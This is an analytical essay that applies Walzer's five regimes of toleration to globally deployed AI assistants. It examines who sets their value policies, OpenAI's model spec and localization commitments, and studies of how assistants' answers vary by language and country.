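# Walzer's Five Regimes of Toleration Applied to Globally Deployed AI Assistants

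## Walzer's idea of toleration and the five regimes

In *On Toleration* (1997), the American political theorist Michael Walzer describes five political arrangements under which people from different national, racial, religious or ethnic groups can live together in peace. He calls them regimes of toleration and takes all five from history: multinational empires, international society (the society of sovereign states), consociations (states that two or three communities run jointly), nation-states and immigrant societies. Sepczyńska (2015), in *O tolerancji politycznej z punktu widzenia Michaela Walzera*, reads them as ideal types and contrasts Walzer's approach with that of philosophers such as John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, who imagine an agreement under ideal conditions and want its terms to govern real ones. Walzer denies that any one set of principles holds for every regime, time and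 place.

An AI assistant with users across the world raises a similar problem. It answers people in Jakarta, Warsaw and Houston who disagree about God, sex and government, and someone has to decide whether the same rules apply to all of them. Walzer was writing about states and religious communities, so any comparison between his regimes and an assistant is an addition to his theory.

### Attitudes and arrangements

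Walzer's subject, as quoted in the magazine Commonweal, is "the peaceful coexistence of groups of people with different histories, cultures, and identities." Toleration in this wide sense covers any peaceful coexistence among groups or people who differ, whatever attitude sustains it. Walzer's full sentence makes coexistence the result of toleration, as a discussant who debated the book with him pointed out in a paper posted on the Chinese site Douban as *由本书所生发的问题以及作者本人的回应* ("Questions arising from this book, and the author's own response"). Some political realists think the reverse, that toleration can begin only after the fighting has stopped.

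Toleration can also mean a state of mind, and *On Toleration* places five of these on a continuum. The first is resignation, in which people accept difference for the sake of peace, as Europeans did in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries after years of religious killing. The second is a relaxed, benign indifference, the attitude that it takes all kinds to make a world. The third is stoic acceptance, on principle, that other people have rights even when they exercise them in unattractive ways. The fourth is curiosity, a willingness to listen and learn and perhaps to respect. The fifth is enthusiasm, which may be aesthetic, as when a believer sees the largeness of God's creation in human variety, or functional, as when a liberal argues that people need a range of ways of life to choose from for their autonomy to be meaningful.

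The list is probably best read as a sketch, because Walzer's article version of the argument, *The Politics of Difference* (1997), has only four attitudes and leaves out the stoic one.

All five attitudes belong to people, whereas a regime consists of offices, laws and powers, and can keep the peace among people who are not tolerant at all. The clearest case in the book's central chapter, Walzer's *Five Regimes of Toleration*, is the empire. Imperial officials collect taxes, keep order and otherwise leave each community to itself. Neighbouring communities may detest each other, but neither has the power to persecute the other, and the victim of any attempt can appeal to the imperial government. Some Greeks and Turks under Ottoman rule probably respected one another and some did not, but Walzer thinks their peace depended on "their mutual subjection" rather than respect.

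Other regimes achieve a similar result by other means. A government that loathes its neighbour's customs may still leave them alone because an invasion would cost too much. Walzer thinks toleration is the most rational policy in an immigrant society, where people are often unsure how strong their own group is relative to the rest. He regards mutual respect as perhaps the most attractive basis for coexistence, but not necessarily the most likely to develop or the most stable.

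The philosopher Bernard Williams makes a compatible point in *Toleration a political or moral question*. Seventeenth-century Holland treated religious minorities more tolerantly than Spain did, but one can infer little from the policy alone about what the Dutch thought of them, because scepticism or indifference could have produced it.

According to the Douban paper, a participant's summary and so rather weak evidence, Walzer agreed that a tolerant society need not rest on the tolerance of each citizen. But he denied that such a society could last if its citizens were wholly intolerant. He thought at least some of them need real curiosity about other groups, or even enthusiasm. This seems right, and it limits what we can expect institutions to do alone. A peace that rests only on the balance of power gives the stronger side no reason to keep it once the balance shifts.

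### The standard philosophical definition

Most philosophers use "toleration" more narrowly than Walzer does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tolerator judges something negatively, has the power to negate it, and deliberately refrains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* requires a reason to object to a practice, a reason to accept it anyway that outweighs the objection without removing it, and a limit beyond which the reasons for rejecting it are stronger. Without the objection, the attitude is indifference or affirmation.

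The philosopher Andrew Jason Cohen gives the most detailed version in *Defining Toleration*. On his account, a person tolerates someone she opposes, or their behaviour, only if she intentionally and on principle refrains from interfering while believing that she has the power to interfere. Someone who lets a neighbour keep throwing a ball against her wall may be tolerating it, because it annoys her, whereas someone who walks past a baseball game without interest is not tolerating anything. To count as tolerating the noise, the annoyed person must also let it continue because she believes she should. If she does so because she believes she has to, she is only enduring it.

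The definitions differ on whether tolerating others requires the power to suppress them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires actual power, while Cohen requires the belief that one has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires neither, so a powerless minority can count as tolerant if it sincerely holds that it would not suppress others even if it became able to.

Most of the attitudes on Walzer's continuum fail these conditions. Cohen excludes indifference because it involves no opposition, enthusiasm because nobody tolerates what she promotes, and both resignation and moral stoicism because they are forms of putting up with what one cannot change. Curiosity is the only attitude he does not mention, and it would presumably qualify only where some objection remains after listening. Horton, in *Toleration and Multiculturalism*, reads the same list more generously and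 describes the traditional conception of toleration as perhaps a cross between Walzer's resignation and his stoic acceptance, at some distance from indifference.

Horton's reading of stoicism seems closer to Walzer's text. Walzer describes stoicism as a principled recognition of other people's rights. Someone who could interfere but holds back because she recognises such a right meets Cohen's own requirement that restraint be principled.

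This is partly a dispute about a word. *The Contours of Toleration*, a chapter that defends a narrow "normative" conception, concedes that ordinary usage is looser. Cohen (2004), in *What Toleration Is*, cites Walzer's five regimes as different arrangements in which toleration can take place, with one core idea behind them all. That would make the two projects complementary, because Cohen analyses an act and Walzer compares the settings that make coexistence likely. But they fit together only partly, since Walzer's regimes also include much restraint that Cohen would not call toleration.

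Walzer's wide definition is easier to apply to an AI assistant. The standard definition requires settling whether software can disapprove of anything, a contested question about minds, before saying that an assistant tolerates its users' religions. With Walzer's definition, one can leave that question open and examine who made the rules, whom they protect, and what happens to people who break them. But calling an arrangement tolerant in his sense is much weaker praise and does not show that the arrangement is just, because a peace among exhausted or subjugated people also qualifies.

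### Legutko's criticism

The Polish philosopher Ryszard Legutko thinks the wide definition does more damage than this. He argues that treating toleration as peaceful coexistence, and so tying it to political arrangements, blurs the basic political categories of the state, political power, culture and political creed. He adds that Walzer clearly prefers the immigrant society, as the fullest practice of toleration, but fails to identify the cultural or political conditions it needs. In a 1994 essay for Partisan Review, Legutko had already allowed that a broad programme of social change might be good in itself, but asked, "why call it toleration?"

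Walzer's text best supports the charge where the state is concerned, because the five regimes are not the same kind of thing. A nation-state is a state, a consociation is a bargain inside one, and international society has no government. Walzer acknowledges the difference and chooses to compare them anyway. He calls international society an anomaly that is "obviously not a domestic regime," but defends its place on the list by arguing that it is a very weak regime and not mere anarchy. A reader may still doubt that the word "regime" should cover both the Ottoman Empire and the society of states.

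The charge is hard to sustain on political power. Walzer opens a later chapter, on practical issues, with power and says who holds it in each regime: the central bureaucrats in an empire, the majority nation in a nation-state, and communal leaders who argue over budgets and posts in a consociation.

It is harder to judge whether culture can be separated from political creed. Walzer separates them explicitly in the immigrant society. For an Italian-American, "American" is a political identity without strong cultural claims, and "Italian" is a cultural identity without political ones. But he also grants that the supposedly neutral state keeps the language of its first immigrants and, with qualifications, their political culture, and that American schools long taught an English-American version of history. He sees considerable justification for that curriculum, because the country's institutions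 are best understood against such a background. This evidence suggests that the political identity included a good deal of culture from the start, which is roughly what Legutko suspects.

The remark about preconditions seems overstated, since Walzer names several, though he gives no systematic account of them. He says that immigrants to the United States came singly or in families and dispersed, so no group held a territory of its own. He also says that American toleration works easily in part because the churches grew more alike, as Catholics and Jews moved toward a Protestant pattern of weaker clergy and more independent members.

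As for the preference, Walzer does call the toleration of individual choices the "maximal" regime, but in the next sentence he says it is radically unclear whether this will foster group life or dissolve it. Kirkus Reviews, in its 1997 review of *On Toleration*, took the book to defend the approach that works best for the multicultural United States, a narrower claim than the one Legutko attributes to it.

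### The five regimes in outline

A multinational empire, such as Rome or the Ottoman state, governs several communities from a distant centre. It lets them run their own affairs as long as they pay their taxes and keep the peace.

In international society the communities are sovereign states, and each leaves the others' internal practices alone. In principle, some practices should not be tolerated, but no state has a duty to stop them.

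A consociation, such as Belgium, Switzerland or Lebanon, tries to maintain the coexistence found in empires without an imperial ruler. The leaders of its two or three communities divide offices and public money among themselves, and the arrangement lasts as long as each community trusts the institutions that protect it.

In a nation-state, one permanent majority shapes schools, public language and holidays to reflect its own culture. Members of minorities have citizens' rights and may form associations, but they maintain their own culture mostly in private.

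An immigrant society has no permanent majority and no group with a homeland inside its borders. The state deals with individuals and is in principle neutral among their groups, which survive only as voluntary associations.

Walzer's own summary compares the regimes by what they tolerate:

| Regime | What it tolerates | Position of the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational empire | The group, as an autonomous community with its own laws, courts, religious practices, schools and family arrangements | Subject to the community, with minimal outside limits that officials rarely enforce |
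| International society | The group, as a sovereign state with the same range of powers | Subject to the state, again with minimal limits |
| Consociation | The group, within a common citizenship | The state may intervene for individual rights; it does so fully in democratic cases such as Switzerland and weakly in many others |
| Nation-state | Individuals, as citizens and as members of a particular minority | Free to belong loosely, to leave or to assimilate; the state protects them against coercion by the group |
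| Immigrant society | Individuals as such, with their personal choices | Free to make a personal version of the group's culture, which other members have to tolerate |

Walzer warns that the order of the five regimes, which might look like a move from tribe to individual, marks no progress and is not properly chronological. His comparisons support the warning, because the regimes do well on different measures. He calls imperial rule historically the most successful way of incorporating difference, but also autocratic and at times brutal. The nation-state leaves less room for difference than an empire or a consociation, yet it may force groups to be more tolerant of their own members. The abstract of a Spanish version of the argument, Walzer's *La política de la diferencia*, likewise ranks empires above nation-states in tolerance of difference, and it describes consociation as perhaps the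 fairest arrangement for different communities and for that reason the least likely.

### Five questions, and the terms for AI

Comparing an assistant with any of these regimes requires questions that apply to both. The five questions below each draw on something Walzer discusses, though he does not present them as a list.

- Who tolerates? In an empire it is the officials, in a nation-state the majority, and in an immigrant society everyone.
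- What do they tolerate? The object may be a group with its own authority, a person as a member of a minority, or a person's own choices.
- Who sets the limit? An imperial code, for instance, secures some minimal fairness as the centre understands fairness.
- Who enforces the limit? This can come apart from setting it. In international society any state may use force against acts that "shock the conscience of humankind," but none has to, and so the society tolerates more than its principles allow.
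- Who can leave? Dissidents in an empire fled to the capital if they could. Poverty or family duties kept many others where they were.

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. It runs on a model, the trained system that produces the answers. The developer is the company or public body that trains the model and sets the outer limits on what it may do. An operator is a business, government or other body that builds a service on the model and adds its own instructions, such as a bank with a customer helpline or an education ministry that wants a tutor for its schools.

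A value policy is the set of rules and defaults for how the assistant handles moral, religious and political matters. It determines, for example, whether the assistant gives an opinion on abortion when asked, or how it describes a war that two countries remember differently. The policy is uniform if it is the same for all users, and locally varied if it differs by country, community or user. Either kind may contain red lines, which are rules that no operator, government or user may change.

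The five questions carry over with these terms, though some have more than one answer. The party that tolerates might be the developer, an operator or a government that admits the service to its market. The object of toleration might be a country's law, a user's membership of a religious community, or a preference the user typed in that morning. Leaving can mean switching assistants, which may take a user only a minute, or leaving a community, which may mean losing family, work or legal standing. A person who can't leave a community may also be unable to switch assistants, since a household, a school or a state may decide which ones that person can use.

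## Who sets an assistant's values, from training to user settings

Several parties shape an assistant's value policy at different stages. The seven layers below begin with the training data and end with the decision whether to offer the service.

| Layer | Who decides | Does it vary by place? | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Little, since one model usually serves many countries | Mostly not |
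| Training towards intended behaviour | Developer | Little, unless a local version gets extra training | Only indirectly |
| Published rules | Developer | One text for all, with room for local changes | Yes |
| Operator instructions | Operator | Freely, within the developer's rules | Usually not |
| Filters required by law | Government, with the developer or operator carrying them out | Yes | Only if someone discloses them |
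| User settings | User | By person more than by place | Mostly |
| Availability | Developer, operator and government | Yes | Yes, though not always the reason |

### Training

A developer first trains a model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. The collection holds far more writing from some languages, religions and countries than from others, which affects the views the model reproduces most readily. This happens even though nobody chooses a position for the model on issues such as abortion or blasphemy at this stage.

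Most countries have little influence on how models are trained. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a statement of February 6, 2026 on adapting its models to different countries, OpenAI argues that only a few countries can develop frontier models, the most capable kind, and that the rest have to work out how to adapt a model someone else has built. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it offers such adaptations through its OpenAI for Countries programme. If the conclusion is right, though, a local version will usually start from training data that nobody in the country chose.

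The developer then trains the model further towards the behaviour it wants. For example, people or other models may compare pairs of answers so that training can reward the better one. This step directly involves value judgments, because someone has to decide which of two answers about religion is better.

OpenAI trains its models to follow a public document called the Model Spec, first released in 2024. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the present. It gives several reasons why OpenAI's models fall short of that target. Training can lag behind a new text or teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere.

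Outsiders find it hard to measure this gap. According to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, they often cannot tell whether an incident is isolated or systemic. One of its examples is OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, which covers actions that destroy data but does not clearly evaluate whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should. A published rulebook is therefore good evidence of the developer's intentions but weaker evidence of how the assistant will behave for a user in Jakarta.

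### OpenAI's chain of command

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, an arrangement that OpenAI calls the chain of command. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 27, 2025, has five levels. (OpenAI's own word for an operator is "developer", because its business customers develop applications.)

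- **Root.** These rules come only from the Spec and the detailed policies within it. No message can override them, including a message from OpenAI. Most are prohibitions, for instance on behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe or cause direct physical harm. If two root principles conflict, the model should do nothing.
- **System.** Only OpenAI can issue these rules, and it can change them for a particular product or group of users, such as minors.
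- **Operator.** The model should follow an operator's instructions unless a root or system rule forbids it.
- **User.** The model should honour a user's requests within the limits set by everyone above.
- **Guideline.** These are the weakest defaults, and context alone can displace them. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

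OpenAI classes the root and system levels as hard rules and describes most of the rest as defaults, meaning the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb because a hard rule applies, but it should generally agree to insult a user who asks for it for fun, because the rule against abuse is a default.

Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, so they are stronger than guidelines but not hard rules. An operator or user can override them only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI requires this so that a model's factual stance does not drift because of hints in a conversation. An explicit request also keeps the change visible.

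The company also explains why it wants few hard rules. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." This resembles an argument for toleration, although OpenAI doesn't use the word, because a party with the power to impose its moral views is giving a reason not to.

The argument is good but incomplete, because defaults also embody moral judgments, and many users probably never change them. OpenAI seems to accept a similar point when it writes that intelligence alone cannot settle which ethical trade-offs to make. Someone has to choose, and in the process OpenAI describes, its staff do. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from research, safety, policy, legal and other teams approve the final text. The public has no vote but can send criticism, which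 the company credits with many revisions.

### The revision of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced this text. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions do not address. It reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

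The rewrite changed how the Model Spec is presented much more than it changed who has authority over what. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and operators can change. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged." The one demotion he noted was of the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which moved from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

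The commitments on localization, OpenAI's word for adapting a model to a country, very likely also survive. Mowshowitz does not discuss them by name, but in the 2025 text they were in the section on red lines, which he reports as unchanged.

Even so, some of the changes could affect how answers vary by place. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, lists a new default on following relevant social norms. Norms about modesty and criticising the dead differ between countries, so a model that followed this default well would presumably answer somewhat differently in each. Another new part of the Spec covers how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

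The revised Spec still limits this kind of adaptation. Users and operators may explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks people want to hear it. Under this rule, an assistant might use a more formal tone with a user in Turkey, but it should not slant its account of a disputed war in Turkey's favour just because it guesses the user would prefer that.

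Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI's new description of the purpose of root rules puts less weight on preventing physical harm and more on avoiding exposing private information or violating "applicable laws." He thinks this is a bad change, though he adds that most key elements appear in both versions. For a global assistant, the reference to law also means that a rule with the same wording everywhere can have different effects in different countries, because their laws differ.

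### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its equivalent document a constitution. The first version, from May 2023, was a list of principles. According to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and earlier research on AI safety. Many governments have endorsed the declaration, at least on paper, whereas a company wrote the terms of service for its own customers. Anthropic published a new constitution on January 22, 2026.

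According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision may have widened this difference.

This difference affects local variation. With a ranked set of rules, an outsider can look up which party may change a given behaviour. If a developer relies more on a model's character, behaviour depends more on the model's judgment in each case. The same disposition towards tact, for example, might produce different answers in Warsaw and Houston even though nobody wrote a local rule, and those differences would be harder to predict from the document. A model following rules still has to judge which social norms are relevant, but rules make it easier to say who is responsible.

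Microsoft published a similar document in September 2026, as Constantin mentions. According to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), developers around the world now publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

European rules add some pressure towards disclosure. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing each model's intended behaviour in a report. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) lists what the description has to include: the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user writes anything). However, the description is written for regulators,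 and users may not see it.

### Operator instructions

A bank might tell its assistant to discuss only accounts, and a religious publisher might tell its own to answer from within one tradition. Operators can vary these instructions by country as much as they like, within the developer's rules.

Users often cannot see the instructions an assistant receives from an operator or from OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 Spec that users may not know about these instructions, and that the operator's goals may differ from theirs. Operators have a similar problem, because OpenAI can insert system messages whose existence or contents they may not know about.

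This weakens OpenAI's case for treating objectivity as a default. Users who explicitly tell an assistant to change its stance can see that it has changed. But if a newspaper owned by a political party tells its chatbot to defend the party's record, readers don't see that instruction. The ranking of instructions doesn't correct this, because the newspaper's instructions, as the operator's, outrank the reader's.

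Another reason OpenAI gives for trusting operators is that it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to be less competitive in an open market. This is plausible for shopping assistants and travel guides, where an annoyed customer can go elsewhere. It is much less convincing when the operator is an education ministry and the users are pupils, or when an employer approves only one assistant. These pupils and employees did not choose the service and may have no practical way to leave it.

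### What OpenAI promises about localization

OpenAI's February statement divides its commitments into two groups. The red lines apply to all deployments, including those arranged with governments through OpenAI for Countries:

- OpenAI will not let its models help bring about severe harms, among which it lists violent acts, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, mass surveillance and persecution.
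- It will not allow their use for targeted or large-scale exclusion, for manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes.
- It commits itself to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI.

Further commitments apply only where OpenAI provides a product directly to consumers, as it does with ChatGPT:

- People should have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety.
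- Customization, personalization and localization will not override the Spec's binding rules, which for this purpose include the principle of objectivity. Localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented."
- People should be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour and the reasons for them, including any content that the law has required OpenAI to omit.

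In March, OpenAI described a related promise, also limited to products such as ChatGPT: it will never use system messages to compromise objectivity intentionally.

The limit to consumer products matters because many local versions will probably not be consumer products. A government that builds a service on OpenAI's models has to respect the red lines, but it does not have to promise its citizens a balanced account of the facts. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI encourages operators and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer principles but, subject to its usage policies, does not require them to, because the principles "may not make sense in all cases."

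There are legitimate reasons for such flexibility. A tutor for ten-year-olds should probably omit a lot, and a church's assistant need not give equal space to atheism. But the flexibility also covers the only local version that the February statement names, a pilot for students in Estonia, because the pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which appears to be an organisational subscription of the kind the Spec exempts. A nationwide version, such as the one planned for the United Arab Emirates, may or may not be exempt, depending on whether OpenAI or a public body provides it.

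OpenAI answers this concern by saying that users can "always" get a transparent experience from its consumer products. That safeguards an adult with an unrestricted phone, but it does not help someone whose school permits only the official tutor or whose government blocks ordinary ChatGPT.

The red lines would still rule out the worst uses. A ministry could not use a local version to identify dissidents for persecution, and the ban on manipulation might also cover systematic propaganda. But OpenAI does not define in the statement when a slanted account becomes manipulation. A history tutor that praised the nation's founders and said little about their victims would probably not cross a red line, although it would clearly breach the consumer promise about the balance of facts.

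### Omissions required by law

Even within consumer products, OpenAI's promises are in tension. It promises that localization will never change the substance or balance of facts, but in the next item on the same list it explains how it will handle content omitted "due to legal requirements." If a country forbids any mention of the people its police killed during a protest, an account of the protest that leaves out the deaths changes both the substance and the balance of the facts.

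In a clause of the 2025 Spec that reconciles the two, OpenAI promises that localization will not override any principle above the level of a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance." The February statement leaves this exception out of the promise about facts, which makes the promise sound stronger than it is. OpenAI's actual promise is that localization in ChatGPT will not change the facts unless the law requires it, and that OpenAI will disclose any such change.

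The disclosure rules require each affected response to indicate that something is missing, specify the type of information and give the reason for removing it, without revealing the content itself. OpenAI also promises to identify any information it adds. Someone who asks about the protest would thus learn that the answer is incomplete because of the law, and could look for the rest elsewhere. A silent omission is worse because the reader would mistake the partial account for a complete one.

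The notice helps users more when it is specific. "Information about deaths at this event" nearly reveals the content, and a strict government might object to it. "Some political information" would satisfy more governments but tell the user very little. OpenAI's statement does not include a standard for how specific the notice should be.

A government could also forbid the notice. OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its promise or stop offering the product there, and it does not state which it would choose. Informal pressure seems easier to handle in principle. If an official asks OpenAI to soften an answer, there is no legal requirement, so the exception does not apply and the company should refuse.

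Some laws might also conflict with the red lines. If a country required assistants to omit opposition candidates from answers about an election, a developer that complied would arguably be helping to erode participation in civic processes, which OpenAI rules out in every deployment. Disclosing the omission would not resolve the conflict, because the red line has no exception for disclosed uses. OpenAI would have to either read the red line narrowly or refuse to comply with the law.

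OpenAI does not require the notice in services run by governments or other operators. The operator could remove the information through its own instructions or a separate filter that screens answers before they appear. Whether users find out would then depend on the operator's policy and local law.

### User settings and availability

Users make the final choice on many matters, but only on those that every other party has left open. They can ask for blunt answers, save standing instructions, or request the best case for one side of a debate. These choices vary by person, so the same assistant may answer two neighbours more differently than two strangers in different countries. Users can usually see the settings they chose, but they have more trouble seeing what a model has inferred from earlier conversations, which is one reason personalization raises its own problems.

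In ChatGPT, OpenAI's commitments also limit personalization. Memory and preferences may shape style, but they should not quietly override the stronger defaults, such as objectivity. In other services, the operator can prevent users from changing the assistant's perspective, or give them more freedom than ChatGPT does on anything except hard rules.

None of these settings matters to a person who cannot get the service. A developer can decline to offer an assistant in a country, a government can block it or set conditions for admitting it, and a school or employer can choose a different one. The user will notice that the service is missing but may not learn who decided this or why.

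Control over availability also gives governments and developers some bargaining power over the other layers. A government with a large market can require filters as a condition of entry. A developer can refuse and stay out, which keeps its own rules intact but may leave people with only a domestic assistant, whose developer may not have promised to tell them what the assistant omits.

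## How much assistants' answers already vary by country and language

A developer can publish one value policy for the whole world and still release an assistant that answers differently in Turkish and in English. OpenAI's promise that localization will not change the facts covers deliberate changes, but much of the variation that researchers have measured probably comes from the text the models learned from.

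Three questions about this variation are easy to confuse: whose opinions an assistant's answers resemble when it knows nothing about the user, whether its answers change with the language of the question, and whether they change when it knows the user's country. An assistant that gave typically American answers in every language would be uniform but would still favour one country's views. Answers could also change with the language without getting closer to the opinions of the people who speak it.

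### Whose opinions the default answers resemble

The usual method is to give a model multiple-choice questions that pollsters have already asked people in many countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this with one of Anthropic's models in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it.

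One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans chose it. Durmus and colleagues compare such figures using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With only two options, the calculation for the United States goes as follows:

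- Average the two distributions. The midpoint is 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy.
- Measure how far the model lies from the midpoint: 0.0135 × log₂(0.0135 / 0.213) + 0.9865 × log₂(0.9865 / 0.787) ≈ 0.267.
- Do the same for Americans: 0.412 × log₂(0.412 / 0.213) + 0.588 × log₂(0.588 / 0.787) ≈ 0.145.
- Take the square root of the average of these two results: √0.206 ≈ 0.45.

The same steps give the distances for Turkey and Russia. Similarity is one minus the distance.

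| Country | Chose "a strong economy" | Distance from the model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The model's responses here are closest to those from the United States, but not very close. Most Americans also preferred democracy, so much of the distance comes from the model's near-certainty on a question that divides Americans. Durmus and colleagues note that training on human feedback tends to make models favor one answer this heavily. The measure therefore reflects both which answer a model is most likely to give and how likely it is to give it.

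A country's overall score is the average similarity between its people's answers and the model's across the questions. The United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries scored highest. This isn't surprising, since most of the model's training text was in English and most of the people who rated its answers were North Americans.

Later studies found a similar tilt in other models. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) summarises a 2024 study that compared five GPT models with values data from 107 countries and territories. The models' default answers came closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that 12 models cluster towards Western positions that emphasise self-expression.

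"Western" is too coarse a label. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used the European Social Survey and found that models reflected Scandinavian and central European opinion best and that of some Balkan and Baltic countries worst. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was wider than that between groups within any one social or demographic category. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because two of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to pick the middle of the scale, which would favour countries where people avoid extreme answers.

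### The language of the question

Early results suggested that language made little difference. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers did not move towards the opinions of speakers of those languages. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared 19 models in more than 100 languages with 40 million human responses to dilemmas about whom to save. Most models matched human preferences rather weakly, and about as weakly in languages with a lot of training text as in those with little.

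Both results concern how well the answers fit the speakers of a language, but they don't show whether the answers change at all. Later studies found that they do.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, separated the effect of language from the effect of stating a country. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, in seven languages matched to 13 countries. They asked each question without mentioning a country, after the sentence "I am from [country]", and as a request to predict how someone from that country would answer. A further version, which asked the model to answer as if it came from the country, mostly gave results between those of the "I am from" and prediction versions. The table shows how far each model's answers moved from its answers in English with no country mentioned, on a scale from 0 to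 1. The figure in brackets shows how much closer the answers came to the matching human answers, and is negative if they moved away.

| Model | Language only | "I am from X" | Prediction about someone from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 (−0.005) | 0.166 (+0.007) | 0.261 (+0.073) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 (−0.010) | 0.150 (+0.018) | 0.209 (+0.019) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 (+0.012) | 0.168 (+0.038) | 0.238 (+0.075) |
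| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 (−0.034) | 0.169 (−0.007) | 0.255 (+0.034) |

Changing only the language changed every model's answers, but the answers of three of the four models moved slightly further from the views of people who speak that language, so this variation is hardly adaptation to local values.

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, reached a compatible result using free text instead of survey answers. They asked 11 models from five countries to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, topic and language, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A simple classifier, trained only on that combination's passages for and against, then placed the neutral passages somewhere between the two sides.

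After the researchers averaged over different wordings, language accounted for 62% of the remaining variation in these neutral points, and the choice of model for only 12%. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language was consistently to one side of another. The models also shared much of the pattern, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. Amayuelas and colleagues checked whether the pattern followed known cultural groupings and found no match beyond chance. If they are right, switching assistants, which is usually the easiest form of exit for a user, would change the neutral points much less than switching languages would.

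Answers to questions about governments vary by language in a clearer direction. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants then compared the unlabelled answers, all translated into one language, and picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance.

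The researchers then tested 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The less free a country's media, the more favourable the answers about its government were in its own language compared with English. Companies had retired most of the models by the time the study appeared, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) gives an example from this research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines democracy.

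### The user's country

In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, telling the models "I am from X" changed their answers somewhat more than language alone did, and it moved three models' answers slightly towards that country's opinions. Asking for a prediction usually moved the answers much further in that direction. The models evidently have information about national opinion that they mostly do not use when a user only mentions a country.

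This restraint may be good. A Jordanian who asks whether men make better political leaders is not asking what most Jordanians think, and OpenAI instructs its models in the revised Model Spec not to adopt a perspective merely because people seem to want to hear it. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how much an assistant should adapt.

The predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, where public opinion differs visibly from the models' defaults, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. Religion was the easiest subject to predict and trust in institutions one of the hardest, which suggests that the models predict broad contrasts between countries better than details.

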